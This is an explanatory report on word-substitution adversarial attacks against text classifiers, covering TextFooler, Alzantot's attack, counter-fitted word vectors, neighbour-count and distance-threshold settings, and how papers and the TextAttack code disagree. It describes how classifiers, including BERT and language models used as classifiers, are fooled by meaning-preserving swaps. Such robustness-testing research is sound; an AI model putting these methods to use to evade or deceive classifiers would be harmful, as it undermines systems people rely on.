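# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers that limit nearest-neighbour replacements by distance

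## What a word-substitution attack is and why it needs limits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of four topics for a news item. A word-substitution attack replaces some words in a text with words of similar meaning until the classifier outputs a different label. Researchers use these attacks to test classifiers. If a person would agree that the new text means the same as the original, the new label is a mistake, and the attack has found a weakness that ordinary test data did not reveal. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example.

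*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network was trained on 25,000 reviews from the film site IMDB and labelled 90% of unseen reviews correctly. It gave a negative label, with 78.0% confidence, to a review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack then changed five words in the review. "Terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The network labelled the new version positive, with 59.8% confidence, although it was still clearly negative. One of the swaps produced a phrase that is not quite grammatical, "the one part I regarded slightly funny".

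The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Alzantot and colleagues assume black-box access, where the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker can only submit texts, and each submission, called a query, returns the predicted label and the confidence scores. The scores show whether a swap helped even when the label stays the same. For example, if a swap lowers the confidence in "negative" from 78% to 70%, the attacker knows it is worth keeping. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, relies on the same kind of access. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, work in a harder setting where the victim model returns only a label. The easiest setting is white-box access, where the attacker can look inside the model and compute how its output responds to each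 part of the input.

### Why the attacker has to state limits

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for people to see. A limit on the size of the shift is therefore a fair way to define a harmless change. Text has no equivalent limit because, as Alzantot and colleagues point out, a reader can see every changed word. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation.

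The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" in the film review changes only three words but reverses the opinion, so a classifier that then outputs "positive" is right. Without limits, an attacker could report that flip as a success, and could do the same for nearly any text and any classifier. The attacker therefore has to specify in advance which changes count as harmless, and may count only the flips those changes produce.

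Morris and colleagues give this a general form. Let $F$ be the victim, $x$ a text that $F$ labels correctly, and $x'$ the changed text. The attack succeeds if

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C_1(x,x'),\ \ldots,\ C_n(x,x') \text{ all hold.}$$

Each $C_i$ is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that the change must pass. (Some attacks are targeted, meaning they must produce one particular wrong label, but this makes no difference when there are only two labels.) Jin and colleagues write a narrower version with a single constraint, $\mathrm{Sim}(x',x) \geq \epsilon$, where Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1. *SEP-Attack* (2026) instead limits a distance, $d(x',x) \leq \epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ is therefore stricter in the first formula and looser in the second, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

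Morris and colleagues list four properties that constraints try to protect, and illustrate each with a damaged version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Property | What the changed text must do | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Mean the same as the original | "...to a winter's day?" |
| Grammar | Contain no new errors | "Shall I compares thee..." |
| Overlap | Differ in few characters | "...to a 5umm3r's day?" |
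| No suspicion | Look as if nobody had altered it | "Am I gonna compare thee..." |

Not every use calls for all four. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs good grammar. Readers of a pirated PDF may know that the uploader altered it and not care as long as the meaning stays the same. A substitution can also keep a passage's meaning but change its correct label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" and the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

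In practice the constraints are approximate and let some bad changes through. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The victim classifier's label went from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error. Another output, "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction", is closer to the original in meaning but isn't something a reviewer would write.

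### Word vectors and nearest neighbours

To propose replacements automatically, the attacker needs to measure how similar two words are, and word vectors provide a way to do this. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word as a point in space. GloVe, a widely used set of vectors published by Stanford NLP, is built from counts of how often words occur together in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts end up near each other.

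There are two common ways to measure nearness between vectors $u$ and $v$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance,

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2},$$

and smaller means closer. In the course notes University of Toronto's *GloVe Vectors*, "cat" and "dog" lie 2.68 apart. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

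which ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, and larger means closer. If all vectors have length 1, then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$, and both measures put the neighbours of a word in the same order.

The nearest neighbours of a word are the vocabulary words at the smallest distance from it. For "frog", Stanford NLP lists, in order, "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Most of these are the plural or the scientific names of frog groups. "Lizard" is a different animal, but it ranks above "eleutherodactylus", a genus of frogs, so any cut-off that excludes "lizard" also excludes "eleutherodactylus".

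Opposites cause more trouble because words like "fast" and "slow" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are close, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Replacing a word with its opposite can reverse the sentiment of a text, in which case a sentiment classifier that changes its prediction may be correct rather than fooled. Attackers therefore usually work with counter-fitted vectors, which have been adjusted to move listed synonyms closer together and listed antonyms further apart.

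### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for building and running attacks, splits every attack into four components. This is useful because attacks with different names often share most of their components.

1. The goal says what output counts as a win. For the film review, it is any label except "negative".
2. The source of replacements produces a candidate list for each word. The library's term for this is a transformation.
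3. The constraints reject candidates, or whole changed texts, that fail a test.
4. The search method decides which words to replace, in what order and with which of the surviving candidates.

The search is necessary because there are too many combinations of replacements to query them all. A review with 20 replaceable words and eight candidates for each has $9^{20}$ versions, about $10^{19}$. Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines altered texts to produce better ones. TextFooler replaces words one at a time, starting with the most influential.

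The distance limit belongs to the second and third components. Roth and colleagues describe three ways to pick neighbours from a vector space: take a fixed number of the nearest words, take every word within some distance, or take only the words that satisfy both rules. The last of these is the hybrid rule. For a word $w$ it gives

$$S(w) = \{\, v : v \text{ is among the } N \text{ nearest to } w \,\} \cap \{\, v : d(v,w) \leq \delta \,\},$$

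where $N$ is the neighbour count and $\delta$ the distance threshold. (With cosine similarity the inequality turns round, and $\delta$ becomes the least similarity allowed.) Rank proposes and distance rejects. With $N = 7$, the list for "frog" has seven entries whatever their quality, and $\delta$ settles whether "lizard" stays. A word with no close neighbours also receives $N$ proposals, but the threshold may remove every one of them, in which case the attacker has to leave that word alone. TextAttack treats the neighbour count as a setting of the transformation and the distance threshold as a separate constraint, so a researcher can loosen one and hold the other fixed.

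Alzantot's attack and TextFooler both use the hybrid rule, which is still in use. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) defines a word's synonyms as its $k$ nearest neighbours within a set Euclidean distance. The paper develops a defence, and these synonyms are the substitutions that its classifier must withstand.

Other sources of replacements fail in other ways. The simplest is a ranked list with no distance limit. Liang and colleagues take the $M$ nearest words by cosine similarity in counter-fitted space, and keep the resulting text whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If every word on the list is a bad replacement, the text they keep may be bad too.

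An attack that takes its synonyms from a thesaurus doesn't need vectors. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) still does. Some of the swaps are very good, such as "atomic" for "nuclear". But a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the attack often cannot identify which sense the text uses. Ren and colleagues' attack changed "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" in a film review, and the label went from positive to negative. "Laughable" is a synonym of "funny" in some contexts, but it is an insult in a review.

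The third alternative is a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one called BERT. Its proposals fit the sentence, which word vectors cannot ensure because a word has the same vector wherever it appears. But a word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" is just as fluent. *BERT-ATTACK* therefore leaves the original word visible when BERT generates candidates. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT does not separate them from synonyms.

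### Measuring an attack

An invented example shows how the four numbers in most results relate. Suppose the victim labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. The attacker skips the other ten because the victim already mislabels them. Alzantot and colleagues likewise attacked only correctly classified texts, to keep the victim's ordinary errors out of the count. For 63 of the 90, the attack finds a changed text that flips the label and satisfies every constraint.

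- The attack success rate is 63 out of 90, or 70%.
- The after-attack accuracy is 27%, because the victim is still right about 27 of the 100 texts.
- The perturbation rate is the share of words changed. Three swaps in a 20-word text make 15%, and papers report the average over texts.
- The query count is the number of calls to the victim. If the 90 attacks took 9,000 calls, the average is 100 per text.

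If the original accuracy is known, either of the first two numbers can be calculated from the other, because after-attack accuracy equals original accuracy times one minus the success rate (here 0.9 × 0.3). Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which works out to a success rate of 86.6%.

Suppose the attacker then tightens the distance threshold, which excludes words that 45 of the 63 successes depended on. If the search finds no other successful substitutions for those texts, 18 successes remain. The success rate falls to 20% and the after-attack accuracy rises to 72%, though the classifier hasn't changed. The success rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the constraints. Roth and colleagues state that weaker constraints raise attack success but produce worse adversarial examples.

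An attack's success also depends on its access to the classifier and the number of queries it can make. With 100 queries per text and no confidence scores, Liang and colleagues succeeded on 9.7% of Yelp reviews against a BERT classifier. TextFooler, which had the scores and used 827 queries on average, lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6%. The two attacks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the query budget alone, but a low success rate under a tight budget is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable. Under the same 100-query limit, Liang and colleagues changed the classification of 93.5% of texts from a Yahoo topic dataset when the classifier was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with no training on the task, and 46.2% after it was fine-tuned.

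## Choosing the word vectors that propose replacements

A distance threshold can only remove words from a candidate list, not add good replacements that were missing from it, so the choice of vectors limits how good the substitutions can be. Ordinary vectors such as GloVe are a poor choice because they measure the wrong relation between words.

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, distinguish association from similarity. Words are associated if the things they name often occur together, like coffee and cups, and similar if those things share properties or a function, like cars and bikes. Similarity is strongest between synonyms. An attacker needs similar words, because "mug" can often replace "cup" but "coffee" cannot. Vectors built from word co-occurrence counts mix the two relations. Some training methods, such as those that use grammatical relations between words, separate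 them better. But Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, point out that even these methods generally produce vectors that don't distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

Their remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts vectors after training. These are the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe before and after the procedure:

| Word | Before | After |
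|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting removes "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the list for "expensive", and other compass points from the list for "east". But the new lists still include words that aren't synonyms. The list for "expensive" contains the verb "afford", and the list for "British" contains "London" and "BBC", which are associated with the word but don't mean the same thing.

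### How counter-fitting works

The procedure starts from a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each word, a set $S$ of synonym pairs and a set $A$ of antonym pairs. It looks for new vectors $\mathbf{v}'_i$ that minimize a total cost. Distance is cosine distance, $d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v)$, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

The first term of the cost pushes antonyms apart:

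$$AR = \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max\bigl(0,\; m - d_{\cos}(\mathbf{v}'_u, \mathbf{v}'_w)\bigr).$$

Mrkšić and colleagues write the margin as δ, but this report uses $m$ because δ already stands for the attack's distance threshold. They set $m = 1.0$. An antonym pair with a cosine of 0.7 has a distance of 0.3 and adds 0.7 to the loss. Once the two vectors are at right angles, the pair adds nothing, so the procedure stops pushing them apart.

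The second term pulls synonyms together:

$$SA = \sum_{(u,w)\in S} \max\bigl(0,\; d_{\cos}(\mathbf{v}'_u, \mathbf{v}'_w) - \gamma\bigr).$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the value they use, a synonym pair adds to the loss unless its vectors point in the same direction. *BERT is Robust!* (2021), a critique of these attacks, accordingly gives the ideal cosine in a counter-fitted space as 1 for perfect synonyms and 0 for perfect antonyms. Real pairs don't reach these values because the terms in the loss conflict.

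The third term preserves the old space:

$$VSP = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in R(i)} \max\bigl(0,\; d_{\cos}(\mathbf{v}'_i, \mathbf{v}'_j) - d_{\cos}(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)\bigr).$$

$R(i)$ is the set of words that lay within a radius of 0.2 of word $i$ before the procedure began. (Mrkšić and colleagues found little difference in quality for radii up to 0.4.) The term penalises old neighbours for moving apart, which protects the information in the original vectors, learned from very large amounts of text. It can work against the first term, since an antonym pair that started inside the radius is penalised both for staying close and for separating. Old neighbours can move closer without penalty, and no term applies to words that were not neighbours unless they are on one of the lists, so the objective does not stop two unrelated words from drifting together.

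The total is $k_1 AR + k_2 SA + k_3 VSP$ with equal weights. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the vectors in many small steps, reduces it over 20 passes. A full run takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

The word pairs came from two lexicons. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) supplied synonyms and some antonyms, and WordNet supplied only antonyms. Together they gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, the most frequent in a collection of film and television subtitles. Each synonym pair contains two words, so the average word appears in only about 0.8 synonym pairs, and at least one word in six appears in none. The nearest neighbours of those words depend on the original vectors and any indirect shifts the procedure causes. A technical term that is rare in subtitles may have no vector, in which case the attack cannot propose a replacement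 for it.

A tester can add pairs to the lists. Mrkšić and colleagues built the method partly for dialogue systems that book restaurants, where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" is a serious error, and for these systems they also treated "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms. Someone testing a topic or sentiment classifier could likewise add antonym pairs made up of words that decide the label.

### Scores on SimLex-999

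SimLex-999 is a set of 999 word pairs with human similarity ratings. Hill and colleagues paid 500 native English speakers to rate similarity and ignore association. Raters for an older test, WordSim-353, were told to count antonyms as similar, and they scored the associated words "coffee" and "cup" above "car" and "train". Even without such an instruction, many workers accepted antonyms such as "good" and "bad" when *BERT is Robust!* first asked them about word pairs, and the researchers had to add a note explaining that the question was whether the meaning stayed the same.

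The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the pairs' vector similarities and their human ratings. It is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Mrkšić and colleagues tested GloVe and Paragram-SL999, a set of vectors that other researchers had trained on the Paraphrase Database to emphasise similarity. They compared counter-fitting with retrofitting, an earlier method that only pulls similar words together.

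| Vectors | Unchanged | Retrofitted | Counter-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Paragram-SL999 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For comparison, the rankings of two human raters correlate at 0.67 on average, and a single rater's ranking correlates at 0.78 with the combined human ranking. The 0.78 figure is the fairer ceiling because the vectors are also scored against the combined ranking.

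Most of the gain comes from the antonyms. WordNet antonyms alone raise GloVe from 0.41 to 0.52, while PPDB synonyms alone raise it only to 0.46. For Paragram, WordNet antonyms alone raise the score to 0.74, and adding the synonyms changes nothing, presumably because Paragram was already trained on PPDB. Counter-fitting therefore helps an attacker mainly by leaving fewer antonyms among the proposed replacements, and much less by finding new synonyms.

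Mrkšić and colleagues also examined 17 pairs that the original Paragram vectors had badly misranked. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including "south" and "north". Five of the eight were on neither list, so the procedure has useful indirect effects. The errors for "groom" and "bride" and for "dinner" and "breakfast" remained.

Jin and colleagues chose these vectors for TextFooler because of their SimLex-999 score, and described them as "specially curated for finding synonyms". The score supports that description less than it seems to. One of the eight corrections brought "cat" and "lion" closer together, which suits a similarity test because both are felines, but replacing "cat" with "lion" would change the meaning of almost any sentence. The test also covers 999 pairs that researchers picked in advance, whereas an attack uses the few nearest words out of 76,427. Vectors can therefore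 rank the chosen pairs well and still place poor replacements nearest to a word.

### Which vectors the attacks actually load

Alzantot and colleagues report that they counter-fitted GloVe vectors "to ensure that the nearest neighbors are synonyms". Jin and colleagues used the vectors of Mrkšić and colleagues but did not say which original vectors these were made from. Later papers usually call both sets counter-fitted GloVe.

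The code most people now run uses different vectors. In TextAttack's version of TextFooler, a comment describes the source of the 50 neighbours as counter-fitted Paragram-SL999 vectors, and its version of Alzantot's attack has a similar comment beside its eight. Both versions load their vectors through a shared function with "GLOVE" in its name, but the file is called "paragram.npy". The confusion probably comes from the repository where Mrkšić published the method. Its ready-made vectors, which score 0.74, come from Paragram, but its tool starts from GloVe by default.

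The difference affects replication. A researcher who reads "counter-fitted GloVe" and runs the tool with its default settings gets vectors that score 0.58, with different neighbours at different distances. A threshold chosen for one set of vectors may remove more or fewer words when applied to the other. Reports of an attack should name the vector file as well as the method. The victim's own vectors don't matter here, because the attacker uses a separate set.

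### What the candidate lists contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked how many of the proposed words are synonyms. They used a public collection of texts from AG News, a dataset of short news items on four topics, that other researchers had attacked with TextFooler. The attack had fooled a BERT classifier on 5,885 texts.

For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space. They used a program to predict the word's sense in its text, then classified each neighbour using WordNet. A matched-sense synonym is one that WordNet lists for that sense. The other categories were synonyms for the word's other senses, antonyms, inflected or derived forms (such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend"), and "others" for everything else. They did the same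 with 30 candidates from BERT, first with the original word hidden and then with it visible.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
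| Others | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted lists contain the most synonyms of the three, but only about one matched-sense synonym for every four or five words attacked. More than 90% of the candidates are "others".

The words TextFooler finally put into the texts have almost the same make-up. Of its 49,510 swaps against BERT on AG News, 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms, 3.3% were synonyms of another sense, 5.0% were inflected or derived forms, and 90.9% were "others". On the longer IMDB film reviews, 1.4% were matched-sense synonyms and 88.3% were "others". The comparison is only approximate because TextFooler draws on 50 neighbours and Chiang and Lee sorted 30, but the distance threshold and the other filters evidently let most of these words through.

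How bad this is depends on what the "others" are, and nobody rated them. Chiang and Lee require a valid replacement to be, at minimum, a synonym listed in WordNet. This standard is strict, since a reader might accept "group" for "team" in many headlines even if WordNet doesn't list it, so 27.22 overstates the number of unusable words by an unknown amount. Some matched-sense synonyms may also be unusable because they don't fit the words around them. Errors by the program that guesses senses could move synonyms between the first two rows of the table, but they wouldn't change the size of "others".

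The zero for antonyms also needs careful interpretation, because Chiang and Lee identified antonyms with WordNet, one of the two sources of the antonyms that counter-fitting pushes apart. The result confirms that counter-fitting removes the opposites listed in its sources. It is weaker evidence about pairs that WordNet doesn't list, such as phrases of praise and blame that are opposites only in a review.

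The lists that Chiang and Lee print suggest that many of the "others" are unusable. One set comes from a headline that begins "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The 30 neighbours of "team" include "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "computers", "equipments" and "chore". The neighbours of "private" include "personal" and "confidential", but also "camera", "deprived" and "soldier". Those of "on" include the French "sur" and the Spanish "sobre". TextFooler's version of the headline begins "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline", and "around", "privy" and "remit" were all on the lists. BERT's candidates for the hidden word "private" were no better, and included "google", "baltimore" and "donald".

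These examples come from a single text, so they can't establish the proportion, but they show that a useful check would take little work. Chiang and Lee recommend that anyone designing a source of replacements test it directly, either by having people judge the candidates or by sorting them as they did. A tester can print the lists for a few dozen words from the target dataset and read them before running an attack.

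### One vector for all the senses of a word

Some bad candidates would remain even with better synonym lists, because TextAttack looks up neighbours by the word alone. It stores one vector for each word and a precomputed table of that word's neighbours, so "private" gets the same 30 neighbours in a headline about a spaceflight company as in a story about an army private. "Soldier" is a reasonable candidate in the army story but makes no sense in the spaceflight headline.

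Chiang and Lee illustrate the problem with a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". In "the travel agent recommends not to travel", the word means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A synonym for this second sense doesn't work in the review, where it would give "I highly urge it".

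Counter-fitting can make this worse. If the synonym list pairs "recommend" with both "commend" and "urge", the second term of the objective is zero only when all three vectors point the same way. "Commend" and "urge" then become neighbours, although neither can replace the other. Under any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, such as Euclidean distance, two words that each lie within $r$ of a third lie within $2r$ of each other. A word's vector therefore cannot be close to the synonyms of two senses unless the two groups are also close to each other.

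The antonym list has the opposite effect. Mrkšić and colleagues treated two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed, so one opposed pair of senses pushes the words' vectors apart, even for texts where the words have other meanings. The errors that counter-fitting failed to correct include the pairs "dumb" and "dense", and "strength" and "might". People rated both pairs as much more similar than their vectors indicated, probably because "dense" usually describes materials and "might" is usually a verb, and the vectors mostly reflect those uses. An attacker's list of replacements for "strength" may therefore leave out "might".

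A thesaurus keeps a word's senses separate, but this helps only if the attack uses the distinction. The WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues pools the synonyms of every sense. Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 of its swaps on AG News and found that 20.2% were matched-sense synonyms and 75.4% were synonyms of another sense. A second count in their appendix, for the same attack and type of victim, gives 16.2% and 73.2%. The share of matched-sense synonyms is far higher than TextFooler's 0.8%, though WordNet was both the source of the words and the standard for judging them. Chiang and Lee recommend that such attacks identify the sense first and take synonyms only from that entry. A nearest-neighbour attack has no separate entries, so it has to rely on later checks that look at the surrounding text.

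## Setting the neighbour count and the distance threshold

The distance threshold ignores context, but it can remove words that are far from the original in any text. The number of words it removes depends on both the threshold and the neighbour count, so a tester has to set the two together.

### What each limit does alone

If an attack sets a neighbour count N but no distance threshold, a word with only two good replacements still gets N proposals. For "sets" in the spaceflight headline, the 30 nearest neighbours that Chiang and Lee print include "defines", "establishes" and "determines", but also "gambling", "toys" and the French "jeux". A smaller N would shorten this list, but it would also remove good candidates for words with many synonyms. Chiang and Lee add that a smaller N often lowers the attack success rate, so attackers rarely choose one to improve quality.

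With a threshold and no count, the length of the list depends on how many words lie close to the original word. A rare technical term may have no neighbours within the limit, while a common adjective may have dozens. Long lists can require many queries, because a greedy search like TextFooler's queries the victim model once for every candidate that passes the filters. OpenAttack, another software library for attacking text models, returns at most 50 neighbours within the threshold by default, but returns all of them if the user sets the count to "None".

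In the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the threshold δ affects which words the attack tries to replace, as well as what it replaces them with. The attack picks the next word to replace at random, with probability proportional to the number of neighbours the word has within δ. A word with 12 such neighbours is three times as likely to be picked as a word with four, and a word with none is never picked.

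### How the two limits combine

The count and the threshold both keep words from the top of the same ranking, so the combined list is simply the shorter of the two. If $n_\delta(w)$ is the number of words within the threshold of $w$, the number of candidates left is

$$|S(w)| = \min\bigl(N,\; n_\delta(w)\bigr).$$

In this invented example, a word's eight nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.51, and every other word is below 0.5. The table shows how many candidates remain under different settings.

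| Least cosine allowed (δ) | N = 3 | N = 8 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| No threshold | 3 | 8 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.9, raising the neighbour count N from 3 to 50 changes nothing because the threshold is already the tighter limit. With N = 3, lowering the threshold below 0.81 has no effect, since the count then limits the candidates. With N = 50 and no threshold (bottom right cell), 42 of the 50 candidates have cosines below 0.5.

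Jin and colleagues write that a larger N or a lower δ gives more varied candidates and less similarity to the original text. For any single word, changing a limit has this effect only if that limit is the one restricting that word's candidates, and this can differ between words in the same text. Suppose one word has 60 neighbours with similarity above 0.7, and another has none above 0.57. With N = 50 and δ = 0.7, the count removes ten of the first word's neighbours, and the threshold removes all of the second's. A tester can find out which limit matters by recording how many neighbours of each word meet the threshold before the count is applied. If nearly every word has fewer than N, there is no point in adjusting N.

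These settings have a large effect on the search because the candidates for different words multiply. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, a benchmark of search algorithms for these attacks, give the number of changed versions of a text as

$$(T+1)^W - 1,$$

where $W$ is the number of words and $T$ the number of replacements available for each. The 1 inside the brackets stands for leaving a word as it is, and the subtraction removes the unchanged text. For a review with 20 replaceable words, a stricter threshold that leaves two candidates per word instead of eight cuts the number of versions from about $10^{19}$ to about $3.5 \times 10^9$. Real words have different numbers of candidates, in which case the total is the product of the separate $(T_i + 1)$ terms, minus one.

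A looser δ tends to raise the success rate because it permits more texts, and as Yoo and colleagues point out, the search is then more likely to find one that the victim model misclassifies.

### Converting between distance measures

Some papers state δ as a Euclidean distance, some as a squared distance and some as a cosine similarity, so the same number can stand for quite different limits. For unit-length vectors, the relation $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$ converts one into another. Morris and colleagues derive it by expanding the squared distance:

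$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 - 2\,(u \cdot v) + \lVert v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v).$$

The last step holds because $\lVert u \rVert^2$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2$ are both 1, and the dot product of two unit-length vectors is their cosine. Rearranging gives $\cos(u,v) = 1 - d^2/2$. A limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean distance allows a squared distance of up to 0.25, which means a cosine of at least 0.875. A limit of 0.5 on the squared distance means a cosine of at least 0.75.

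The next table converts the settings of several attacks, including two not mentioned earlier, TFAdjusted and A2T. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler, and Morris and colleagues chose its threshold from human ratings of word pairs. Yoo and Qi published A2T in 2021, and Chiang and Lee list its settings. The rows marked "library" describe the versions in TextAttack.

| Attack | N | δ as stated | Least cosine | Greatest Euclidean distance | Greatest angle |
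|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFAdjusted | 50 | Cosine 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 26° |
| Alzantot's attack, paper | 8 | Euclidean 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 29° |
| A2T | 20 | Cosine 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 37° |
| Alzantot's attack, library | 8 | Squared distance 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 41° |
| TextFooler, paper | 50 | Cosine 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 46° |
| TextFooler, library | 50 | Cosine 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 60° |

The number 0.5 appears three times in the "as stated" column, each time with a different meaning. It is one of the strictest limits in the table when it is a Euclidean distance and the loosest when it is a cosine.

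The conversion also explains why Alzantot and colleagues "did not see noticeable improvement using cosine", their reason for choosing Euclidean distance. If the vectors have unit length and the threshold is converted correctly, the same words fall within the threshold under both measures, so no improvement is possible.

The equivalence fails for vectors of other lengths. In general,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert \cos(u,v),$$

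so the distance depends on how long the vectors are as well as on the angle between them. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, but if their lengths are 1 and 2 they are a distance of 1 apart, and a Euclidean limit of 0.5 rejects the pair. Two vectors of length 0.3 at right angles have a cosine of 0 but are only 0.42 apart, so the same limit accepts them. The two measures can then rank the neighbours differently too. An attack that ranks by one and filters by the other may end up with fewer candidates than either limit would leave alone, and the formula $\min(N, n_\delta)$ no longer applies.

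Morris and colleagues say counter-fitted vectors typically have unit length, but ordinary GloVe vectors do not. In the GloVe vectors used in the University of Toronto's course notes, "cat" and "dog" are 2.68 apart, while two unit-length vectors can be at most 2 apart. A tester who loads vectors like these and keeps a Euclidean limit of 0.5 would reject "dog" as a neighbour of "cat", along with most other words.

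TextAttack scales vectors to unit length if the user supplies them through Gensim, a common package for word vectors, but its own loader uses the vectors as they are in the file. So it is worth computing the lengths of a few hundred vectors from the file before converting a threshold.

### Where the papers and the code differ

For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report N = 50 and δ = 0.7, which they describe as an empirical balance between variety and similarity. But their pseudocode takes the N nearest words and omits δ, so an implementation based on the pseudocode alone would have no word-level threshold.

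The developers of TextAttack set the limit at 0.5. In a comment beside the setting, they explain that the paper gives 0.7 but that their analysis of the released code and some empirical results showed 0.5. The instructions for the original code, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' index page *TextFooler*, explain six command-line arguments. None of them sets δ, so a user who follows the instructions runs whatever value is in the code without seeing it.

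If the TextAttack developers are right, Jin and colleagues got their published results with a looser limit than their paper describes. For the invented word above, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 keeps all eight candidates instead of five.

A minimum cosine of 0.5 between a word and its replacement can let through swaps that change a text's meaning, as in the AG News texts that Chiang and Lee studied. These texts come from TextAttack's version of TextFooler, so every replacement should meet that limit. In one story, "arthritis patients in Singapore" became "bursitis patients in Malaysia". In another, the company name "Federal Mogul" became "Canada Mogul". In a story about spaceflight, "manned rocket" became "desolate bomb". Chiang and Lee took the first two examples from the first and last successful attacks in the collection to avoid picking the worst ones. Two texts are too few to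 estimate how common such errors are, and some of these swaps might also pass at 0.7.

Alzantot's attack has a similar discrepancy. Alzantot and colleagues report a Euclidean limit of 0.5. In TextAttack's version, a comment also describes the limit as a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but the code below it applies the number to a quantity called "mse_dist". The name suggests a mean squared error, which would divide the sum of squared differences by the number of dimensions. The library doesn't divide, and its "mse_dist" is the plain squared distance. (The distinction is important, because with 300 dimensions a limit of 0.5 on the true mean would allow a squared distance of 150. Unit-length vectors can't exceed 4, so the filter would never reject anything.)

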